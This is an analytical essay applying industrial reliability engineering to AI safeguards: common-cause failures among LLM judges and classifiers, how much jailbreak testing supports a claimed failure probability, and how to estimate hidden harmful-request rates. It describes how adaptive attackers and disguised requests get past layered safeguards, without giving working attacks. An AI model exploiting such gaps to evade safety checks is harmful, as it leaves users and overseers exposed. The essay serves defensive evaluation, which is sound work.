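Process engineers use *layer-of-protection analysis* to decide how much protection a hazard needs. They take the frequency of an initiating event, such as a controller failure, and multiply it by the PFD of each independent layer that could prevent the accident. If the controller fails once in ten years and two layers each have a PFD of 0.05, the calculated frequency is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one accident in 4,000 years.

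A *common cause failure* disables several layers at once. Two valves from the same faulty batch may stick together, and a technician may set two pressure sensors to the same wrong limit. The usual allowance is the *beta-factor model*, which takes β as the share of a layer's failures that also disable the other. For two similar layers with PFD p, the combined PFD is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

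With p at 0.05 and β at 10%, this gives 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.007. The accident now occurs about once in 1,400 years. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each layer's failures but for about 70% of the combined PFD. They also limit the benefit of improving each layer. Cutting each layer's PFD to 0.005 would reduce the simple product a hundredfold, but with β still at 10%, the combined PFD would fall only 13-fold.

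The simple product is also wrong for two hardware channels with no shared cause if the plant tests both at the same time. The chance that each has failed rises from zero to λT between tests, so both are most likely to be down just before the next test. The average of (λt)² over the interval is (λT)²/3, a third higher than the (λT)²/4 found by multiplying the two averages of λT/2. For two channels with a PFDavg of 0.05, the result is 0.0033 instead of 0.0025, and a common cause share of 10% raises it to about 0.0077. Testing the channels alternately, half an interval apart, would lower the 0.0033 to about 0.0021. For a chatbot, this correction matters only for sudden failures such as disconnected classifiers.

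The method for quantifying common cause failures in Part 6 of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) covers only hardware-related failures, so a developer can't look up the common cause factor β for a model and its classifiers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI security, where everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds.

### How often AI safeguards fail together

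The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has warned that using a model to guard the same model risks *common mode failure*, in which both fail in the same way for the same reason. If the model never learned to recognise harmful requests written in an obscure code, a second copy that checks the conversation has the same gap. Two different models may also share gaps if their developers trained them on similar text or the same list of known jailbreaks.

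Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do. The test set contained 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss if independent | Both miss in the test |
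|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge in the first pair missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The beta-factor formula gives 5.2% only if β is about 46%, far above the 10% in the plant example. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. Any two of the four judges equaled only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the text patterns combined with one judge equaled 1.9 to 2.1.

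Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same company. This gives the York warning some support and extends it, since a developer can't expect independence just from buying the guard from another company.

Yang's result for the text patterns is less certain. He detected no correlation with the judges but could not establish independence, and nobody in his test was trying to defeat the safeguards. On another team's collection of risky code, the pairs that included text patterns were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The patterns also missed 53% of harmful actions in a field they were not written for, and a layer with that miss rate would add little protection even if it were independent.

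His comparison also depended on how he counted requests for human review. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral to a person counted as a catch, but 9.8% if it didn't. The same issue arises with a control-room alarm, which protects the plant only if an operator responds.

Unequal difficulty can produce this overlap without any shared fault. Suppose two layers never fail on 90% of goals, and each fails half the time, independently, on the remaining 10%. Each layer has a PFD of 5%, but both fail on 10% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5% of demands, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their PFDs. Yang credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Because an attacker needs only one successful attempt but has to get past every layer, unequal difficulty makes repeated attempts less likely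 to succeed than multiplication suggests, but it also makes a second layer less protective.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for this effect in jailbreak safeguards. For two layers that fail on the same input with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they give the combined failure probability as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. Two layers at 0.05 with no correlation give 0.0025. With ρ at 0.43, the median for Yang's pairs of judges when referrals count as misses, they give about 0.023.

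They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked each one separately on the same 100 harmful goals. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. These correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The attack tended to succeed on the same goals each time. Goal difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards, but only 34% on a more strongly trained model. Yang's estimates for his judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty.

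The safeguards together did much worse than multiplying their separate failure rates predicts. Six safeguards, excluding the guard model, each let through between 65% and 75% of attacks when tested separately. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, partly because each rate includes the model's own refusals, which the product counts six times. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded. Counting only the goals on which every safeguard had failed separately gave a prediction of 47%, which was still too low.

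The layers also interfered with each other on harmless requests. All seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, including 23 of the 100 that no single safeguard had refused. In a plant, these 23 would be spurious trips caused by combining the layers. Vicuna-7B is weak by present standards, so the percentages don't carry over to current services, but the reasons for not multiplying the layers' failure probabilities still apply.

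### What a further layer is worth

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer still helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through, and that correlation only reduces the gain. Yang's second judge cut the combined miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%, although it was similar to the first. Two plant layers with a tenth of their failures in common still fail together only one-seventh as often as a single layer fails.

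Defenders of layering can also reply that differently built layers share fewer weaknesses. A text pattern can match a forbidden command even inside a persuasive story, while a language model can recognise a harmful plan whose wording no pattern covers. An account ban doesn't depend on detecting a new jailbreak if the same person's earlier attempts were already detected. Yang's test supports the general idea, at least for the kinds of action the patterns covered.

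The weakness in this reply is that an attacker can search for a request that defeats both layers, even if ordinary requests rarely do. So two layers that fail on different inputs in a test may fail together in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the comparison with redundant machinery fails here, because models of machinery assume a fixed distribution of demands, while an attacker chooses the demands on an AI safeguard. A correlation measured without such an attacker is better evidence about accidents and unskilled misuse than about a determined attack.

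A developer can avoid assuming independence by using a different number for the second layer. The combined failure probability is always

p₁ × (probability that layer 2 fails when layer 1 has failed).

The second judge in Yang's pair missed 10.5% of cases on its own but 49% of the cases the first judge missed, so the second factor is 49%. Comparably, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers missed about 5% of the prompts that had already got past refusal training. A developer who multiplies by this kind of figure counts the overlap correctly for the attacks in the test.

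To estimate the dependence between safeguards in a live service, the developer would need every layer to judge the same requests, including those that another layer has already blocked. A system that stops at the first refusal leaves no record of what the later layers would have done. For determined attackers, the developer would also need red teams to attack the system with and without a given layer, with equal time and full knowledge of the safeguards. If the red teams achieved 20% of their goals without the layer and 4% with it, the layer would cut their success rate by a factor of five, whatever its failure rate when tested alone.

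That difference can be much smaller than you would expect from testing the layer alone. Yang added patterns for cloud services that cut the pattern layer's own misses by 20%, but the new patterns caught nothing that had got past any three of the judges.

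## How much testing a claimed failure probability needs

Even when safeguards pass every test, a developer needs to know how low a failure probability the results support. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and gets no harmful help. The observed failure rate is zero, but safeguards that fail on 1% of harmful requests would pass all 100 tests 37% of the time.

### Tests without a failure

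If safeguards fail on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a PFD below p at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough demands that safeguards as bad as p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so the tester needs about 4.6/p demands. The next table gives the number of failure-free demands needed to show that the PFD is below the upper limit of each low-demand band.

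| Band | PFD below | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A test can still support the claim after a failure, but the number of demands needed for 95% confidence rises from 3/p with no failures to about 4.7/p with one and 6.3/p with two. The tester should choose the number of demands in advance, because someone who extends the test after each failure gets more than one chance to pass.

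An informative annex in BSI's *BS IEC 61508 7 2000* (2000) describes a probabilistic approach to judging pre-developed software by its operating history, and its figures match the derivation above. To claim a failure probability below 10⁻ˣ, engineers need 3 × 10ˣ failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%. For functions rated by failures per hour, hours replace demands. A claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the SIL 1 limit, needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, at 95% confidence.

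The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the PFD is below p. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and gives the probability of future failures directly. They find that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, for demands, if every value of the PFD was equally likely before the test, the chance of m more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 clean tests, the safeguards therefore have about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000 demands. A service that receives 1,000 harmful requests an hour would reach that number in 30 hours.

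### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers hold only under the conditions for statistical testing given earlier: demands are drawn at random from the real demand profile, outcomes are independent, judging is correct and the system does not change. Red teams violate most of these conditions, often for good reasons.

The demand profile is the hardest to reproduce. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) discusses the same problem in image recognition. Researchers usually choose some categories and collect images for each by whatever means is convenient, so the usual guarantees about sampling error don't apply, however large the collection is. The paper gives a hospital as an example of a setting where random sampling may be possible. All the X-rays taken there in a year could serve as a random sample of its X-rays, if the images change little from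 year to year. The equivalent for a chatbot would be all the harmful requests it receives in a month, but the developer would first have to find them.

Red teams deliberately depart from the profile because their job is to find failures. Their success rate therefore usually overstates how often safeguards fail with ordinary users. In the earlier invented example, safeguards failed on 40% of custom-built attacks but on only 0.33% of an ordinary month's harmful requests. The same exercise may understate how often safeguards would fail against the best attacker who will ever try, who may have more time, a better model to write the attacks, or a trick that nobody had thought of when the exercise ended. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming can show that the attacks people tried failed, but it can't show that no successful attack exists.

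Red-team queries are also far from independent. Suppose a team sends 30,000 queries, made up of 100 variations on each of 300 ideas, and each idea works either in every variation or in none. The team has effectively run 300 tests, which support a PFD below 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent queries would support. Learning from refusals, described earlier, makes the queries even less independent.

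A judge's mistakes matter even when the test appears to find no failures. If the judge detects only a share s of harmful answers, the tester needs about 3/(s × p) demands. A judge that misses 16.4% of harmful answers, as the MLCommons judge did on its labelled set, would raise the requirement for SIL 4 from about 30,000 to 36,000 demands. This correction holds only if the judge misses answers at random. If it never detects harmful help written in a certain code, no number of tests will reveal those failures.

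The last condition conflicts with how developers maintain their safeguards. Under the daily retraining that Clymer and colleagues describe, the count of failure-free demands strictly speaking returns to zero every 24 hours. An automated test could send 30,000 prompts within a day, but a human red team may need weeks. The count should restart even when an update only repairs a known jailbreak because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a repair can introduce a new fault. The only direct way to rule this out is another long period without failure.

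Anthropic's bounty programme shows how wrong this calculation can be. If its 569,000 unsuccessful queries had been random demands, they would have supported a failure probability below 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is beyond SIL 4. Experts later found universal jailbreaks in the same system. The queries were not a random sample, many were presumably attempts to improve earlier ones, and the success criterion did not count answers to single questions.

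Developers often report the hours a red team spent, such as the 1,736 hours on Anthropic's second-generation system, but hours can't be converted into a number of random demands. In 1,000 hours, one team might try ten difficult ideas for 100 hours each, while another tries 1,000 simple ones for an hour each. Dividing the total hours by the average time per query doesn't help, because most queries may be steps towards a single attack.

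### The limit from software engineering

Engineers faced this problem with computers that fly aircraft long before chatbots existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement that a system fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy of the system would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

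They also examined *reliability growth models*, which use the improvement from earlier bug fixes to predict the reliability of the repaired program. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would be expected to take 340,000 years of testing.

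Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each repair leaves behind faults that contribute less to the failure rate. When tests of a command-and-control system reached an estimated mean time to failure of 289 units, they had run for 22 times that long. When the estimate reached 1,054 units, they had run for 70 times that long. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Developers who repair jailbreaks as they find them can expect a similar pattern, at least until someone publishes a rare jailbreak and others begin to use it.

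Both papers conclude that testing alone can't demonstrate such low failure rates. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, even though Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

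Chatbots seem at first to be easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli note one exception to their conclusion, a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If real inputs arrived once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their ten-hour requirement. The nerve-agent function in the earlier example seems to qualify, since it faces one serious attempt every two years. At ten seconds a prompt, a developer could run 30,000 tests in about 83 hours on one connection, and much faster on many connections.

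That calculation counts a prompt as one demand. If the demand is instead a campaign of at least two weeks, like the misuse attempts that Clymer and colleagues count, the 29 failure-free campaigns for SIL 1 would take more than a year of work. SIL 2 would take over 11 years, and SIL 4 about 1,150. Several teams could work in parallel, but they would all have to finish before the developer changed the system. The old limit on testing therefore applies at much less demanding failure probabilities than the one for aircraft.

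Littlewood and Strigini consider three kinds of evidence that could supplement testing: experience with similar products, models that combine the reliability of a system's parts, and mathematical proof. They find that each adds some confidence, but not enough to reach the highest levels. A good record with earlier products is weak evidence because nobody can measure how similar two programs are. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever causes a failure.

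Kezins and colleagues attempted such a proof for classifiers that detect toxic text. They recorded each classifier's internal representation of 10,000 toxic examples, enclosed the points in boxes, and calculated the lowest toxicity score anywhere in each box. If that score were above the blocking threshold, the classifier would provably catch everything in the box. None of the three classifiers passed with any arrangement of boxes. This doesn't necessarily mean that someone could have typed a toxic prompt that the classifier would miss, because the low-scoring points in a box may not correspond to any real text. Even a pass wouldn't have covered harmful prompts that fall outside the boxes. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic examples that the researchers had held back.

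### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Failure-free testing records only whether each answer was harmful. But a prompt the model refused may have had a one-in-fifty chance of producing a harmful answer or one in a billion, and the difference is evidence about untested prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

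Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value a tester should expect among n queries. A test of 900 queries gives a direct estimate of Q(900) but not of Q(90,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the share of queries with scores above ψ, written S(ψ), falls roughly exponentially at the top end, a pattern known as a *Gumbel tail*:

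ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

One query in n has a score above the value at which S(ψ) = 1/n. Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In an invented example, Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so testing ten times as many queries reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. Q(10,000) is therefore about 0.002 and Q(100,000) about 0.017. A developer whose worst query out of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries should expect one of the next 100,000 queries to work about once in 60.

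For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each. They mostly measured the probability that the target model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all their settings for the worst query, including tests of only 100 queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

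They also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling complete answers and checking whether each contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This check is closer to measuring a real failure of the safeguards, although an answer can contain a key term without being useful.

The method extends the reach of a test a hundredfold, but that is not enough to support a SIL-like claim. Each SIL band is a factor of ten wide, so a forecast that is "within a factor of ten" can still be in the wrong band. The forecast also concerns the worst query, while PFD is an average over all of them. If one query in 90,000 works half the time and the others never do, the PFD for a random query is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the SIL 4 band, even though anyone who copies the working query has a 50% chance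 of success.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution and attackers don't adapt to the model. They suggest that past traffic may be representative of future traffic for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries. A forecast of the worst of 90,000 similar prompts doesn't cover a new kind of prompt that someone invents after the test.

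### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for having made them more common. With k sampled answers xᵢ, the estimate is

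(1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ),

where P is the original model's probability of giving that answer, U is the unsafe version's, and h is 1 if a judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

One study of importance sampling tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks, and compared the estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. Importance sampling was about as accurate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. A tester who relied on failure-free answers would need about 30,000 of them to show that the probability was below 10⁻⁴.

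The ordinary samples also showed that a model that refuses a query once may still give a harmful answer on another try. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when it chose the most likely word at each step, but with 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Small changes of wording had an even larger effect. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. The most dangerous of 25 rewordings, which were not designed as attacks, raised it to 0.19. If each wording had its own PFD, the original's would be lower than SIL 4 requires, and the rewording's would be too high for any SIL.

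A developer therefore can't rate a safeguard from one wording of each request. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for many wordings and use those estimates to predict the risk for unseen ones. If a share F of queries has a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and the rest to deployment, and the predictions were close to the results. This was a fairly easy test, since rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups.

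The method needs access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers usually don't. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single prompts to models that do no intermediate reasoning. The estimate is correct on average, but if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, a test with a few hundred samples can miss most of the risk. The smallest estimates are also hard to check, since 10,000 ordinary samples can neither confirm nor refute one reported probability, 5 × 10⁻¹².

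In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of possible answers instead of sampling them. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of likely continuations, have another model judge the end of each branch, and add up the probabilities of the branches judged harmful. To keep the tree manageable, they follow at most two tokens at each step and stop after eight steps.

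They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four open models, none of which gave a harmful answer when it always chose the most likely token. The total probability of harmful continuations ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. They also sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model. Prompts with higher totals tended to draw harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

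The totals can help a red team choose which prompts to try first, but they can't serve as PFDs. Eight tokens may show that the model has begun to comply, not that it will give useful help. The tree also leaves out some of the probability. Even if two tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree is only guaranteed to contain about 92% of the total after eight steps (0.99⁸). The remaining 8% could be harmful, so a measured value of 0.002 doesn't show that the true probability is below the SIL 2 limit of 0.01.

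### Claims that present evidence could support

A developer can already support a numerical claim about single prompts drawn at random from a stated collection. About 3,000 prompts without a failure would put the PFD for that collection in the SIL 3 range, if people checked the answers carefully and the system didn't change. Anthropic's 2025 test of 10,000 synthetic prompts was easily large enough for the failure rate it found. That rate was 4.4%, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7%, well within the SIL 1 range. More prompts of the same kind would make the figure more precise but wouldn't make the collection more like real traffic.

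A claimed failure probability per person is harder to support. In Anthropic's public demonstration, 4 of 339 participants succeeded. If their attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 2.7% per participant, again in the SIL 1 range. But if the other participants had copied the one universal jailbreak, the failure probability would have been close to 100%.

No test described here supports even a SIL 1 claim for skilled, adaptive attackers who can share what they find. The forecasting methods don't change this, because they extrapolate from the kinds of prompt already in the test. If a forecast gives the worst of the next 90,000 prompts a 50% chance of success, the developer still has good reason to delay the release, even though the true figure may be several times lower. A low forecast is less convincing, because attackers have a strong incentive to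 try something the test did not include.

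## Whether the frequency of harmful requests can be measured in mixed traffic

In the vessel example, the ordinary controller has its own pressure sensor, separate from the one that trips the shut-off valve. If the pressure passes the limit and the valve sticks open, the controller's log still records the overpressure, so an engineer can count demands without relying on the protection. A chatbot developer usually has no separate way to detect harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, runs its classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and blocks or redirects requests in some areas. A developer who counts harmful requests by counting classifier flags is using the safeguard itself to measure demand, so the count leaves out any harmful request the classifiers miss, which looks like an ordinary message in the log.

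Calling the service high-demand doesn't remove the need for this count.

### Rare requests and false flags

Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all messages that are harmful, and let q be the share that a detector flags. The TPR is now the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, and the FPR is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Then

q = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π),

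which has the same form as the formula for a judge's errors in a jailbreak test. Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, apply both formulas to the image-sharing site Pinterest. They credit the second to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

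Suppose a service receives a billion messages a day and one in a million is harmful. Its detector flags 95% of harmful messages and 0.05% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 527 is right.

If the developer knows both error rates exactly, the formula returns the true figure of 1,000 harmful messages. If the developer believes the FPR is 0.0499%, the estimate doubles to about 2,050, and at 0.0501% it falls slightly below zero. Both FPR values are off by one in a million, which is as large as the prevalence. An error in the TPR matters much less, since using 90% instead of 95% raises the estimate only to 1,056.

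To measure the FPR with a margin of error of one in a million, at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 1.9 billion messages known to be harmless. The measurement would soon be out of date, because the FPR depends on what people are asking about. Suppose all the false flags come from biology questions, which make up 1% of messages and which the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time. If biology's share rises to 1.1% during exam season, the detector produces 50,000 more false flags a day, fifty times the number of harmful messages.

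People could read the flagged messages instead. A random sample of 10,000 flags would contain about 19 harmful messages, enough to estimate the total number of true flags to within roughly 50%. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless messages, they would add about 100 false positives to those 19. Having several people read each message carefully reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians rating chatbot answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

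Without any human review, the developer may not notice the problem. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police incident logs, found that its model was reliable when it ruled an indicator out but flagged too many incidents, which nobody could have detected from the model's output alone. The researchers needed repeated runs, human review of sampled cases and a statistical correction to get a trustworthy total, and even that correction relied on a single reviewer.

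### What the blocked requests leave out

Suppose the reviewers make no mistakes and confirm that the classifier blocked 950 harmful requests in a day. If the classifier is the only safeguard, its PFD is one minus its true positive rate. If the service receives D harmful requests a day, the developer's log of confirmed blocks contains D × (1 − PFD) of them. The other D × PFD received harmful help, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from ordinary messages. Very different combinations of D and PFD could therefore produce the same 950 blocks.

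| PFD | Demands a day | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 951 | 950 | 1 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 50% | 1,900 | 950 | 950 |
| 90% | 9,500 | 950 | 8,550 |

The developer has one equation with two unknowns, so flags alone can't determine the demand rate, the PFD, or whether either is rising or falling. If confirmed blocks fall from 950 to 475, demand may have halved, or someone may have published a jailbreak that gets half of the previously blocked requests through. In the second case, a developer who reads the fall as a drop in misuse would miss a problem that needs urgent action.

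A red-team test could estimate the PFD independently of the log. If the test put it between 0.1% and 5%, the 950 blocks would imply between 951 and 1,000 demands a day, of which between 1 and 50 would be missed. So a developer with good safeguards may know the demand rate quite accurately but be uncertain by a factor of 50 about the number of harmful answers.

This works only if the red team's PFD applies to the requests people send. If another 1,000 requests a day use a disguise that the red team never tried and the classifier never detects, the log doesn't change, and the true demand rate is twice the estimate.

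### Limits from other evidence

The flagged share sets an upper limit on prevalence. Since TPR · π can't be more than q, π can't be more than q/TPR. In the billion-message example, this limit is 0.053%, or about 527,000 harmful messages a day, although the true number is 1,000. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. If they caught at least half of the harmful requests they were designed to stop, such requests made up no more than 0.1% of queries. This limit is valid but loose, and it depends on an assumed TPR. Checking the flags by hand would tighten it a great deal, because the developer could then divide only the true flags by the TPR.

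#### Random audits

A developer could measure prevalence without the detector by having people read a random sample of messages. The rule for failure-free tests also applies here, so the readers would need about 3 million messages without a harmful one to show, at 95% confidence, that prevalence is below one in a million. At a minute per message, this would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people, and it would expose millions of private messages to the readers.

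Pinterest has found a cheaper way to audit public content. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of views on a given day that went to content violating a given policy. Each day they draw a sample that favors popular items and items with a high risk score. They then weight each item by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by popularity alone. A language model labels the sample, separately from the models that enforce the rules, and people check a random subset. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average.

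Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but the paper's simulation uses a violation rate of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the rate in the billion-message example. The method is much less useful when harmful messages are as rare as in that example and some of them look harmless. Suppose the developer can read 100,000 of the billion messages. The developer draws 50,000 from the million with the highest risk scores, which contain 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages, and 50,000 from the remaining 999 million, which contain the other 100.

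The first half of the sample should turn up about 45 harmful messages, each standing for 20, which gives the correct 900. The second half contains no harmful message on about 199 days out of 200, so the estimate for each of those days is 900. On the remaining day it contains one, which stands for nearly 20,000 and raises the estimate to almost 21,000. The long-run average is correct, but on a typical day the developer has no sign of the 100 disguised requests. Finding none in 50,000 sampled messages shows only that there were probably fewer than 60,000 such requests that day.

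Labelling mistakes add to the difficulty. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, about half of the violations recorded by a labeller with an FPR of 0.1% are false positives. They therefore write their labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives, and treat any sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until they have relabelled the same items. For a prevalence of one in a million, the labeller's FPR would have to be well below one in a million.

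#### A second detector

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. This is *capture–recapture*, and a developer with two detectors can try the same calculation. If the detectors find n₁ and n₂ harmful requests, and m of these are in both sets, the estimated total is

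N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose reviewers confirm 950 harmful requests found by the first detector and 800 found by the second, with 760 in both sets. The estimated total is 950 × 800 / 760, or 1,000. Together the detectors found 990 different requests, so both missed an estimated 10.

The capture–recapture formula assumes that the two detectors find requests independently. If another 1,000 harmful requests are written in a code that neither detector can read, the three counts don't change, and the estimate stays at 1,000 when the true number is 2,000. Detectors usually have trouble with some of the same requests, as the overlap between Yang's judges suggests, so capture–recapture will tend to underestimate the demand rate and is more useful as a lower limit.

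The choice of second detector can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that three detectors gave to jailbreak attempts. The linear probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, correlated less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other. But a lower correlation doesn't make the detectors independent, and the attempts came from red-teamers rather than the service's users.

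User reports would be a more independent source. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automatic detection and user reporting as two parts of the company's moderation system for the features that European law covers. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with measured prevalence, which suggests that the two measures contain different information. But people report content they object to, and in a private chat the only reader of a harmful answer is usually the person who asked for it.

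#### Incidents that come to light later

Some missed requests come to light when the police or a victim traces a crime back to a chatbot. These cases provide evidence about D × PFD, the part missing from the log. If a developer learns of four such cases in a year, and one missed request in 500 leads to a traced case, the estimate is 2,000 missed requests. The 95% range is wide, from about 550 to 5,100, because the estimate is based on only four cases. The larger problem is that nobody knows whether the share that comes to light is one in 500 or one in 50,000. The share must also differ between hazards, since a fraud victim has more reason to complain than someone whose attacker gave up.

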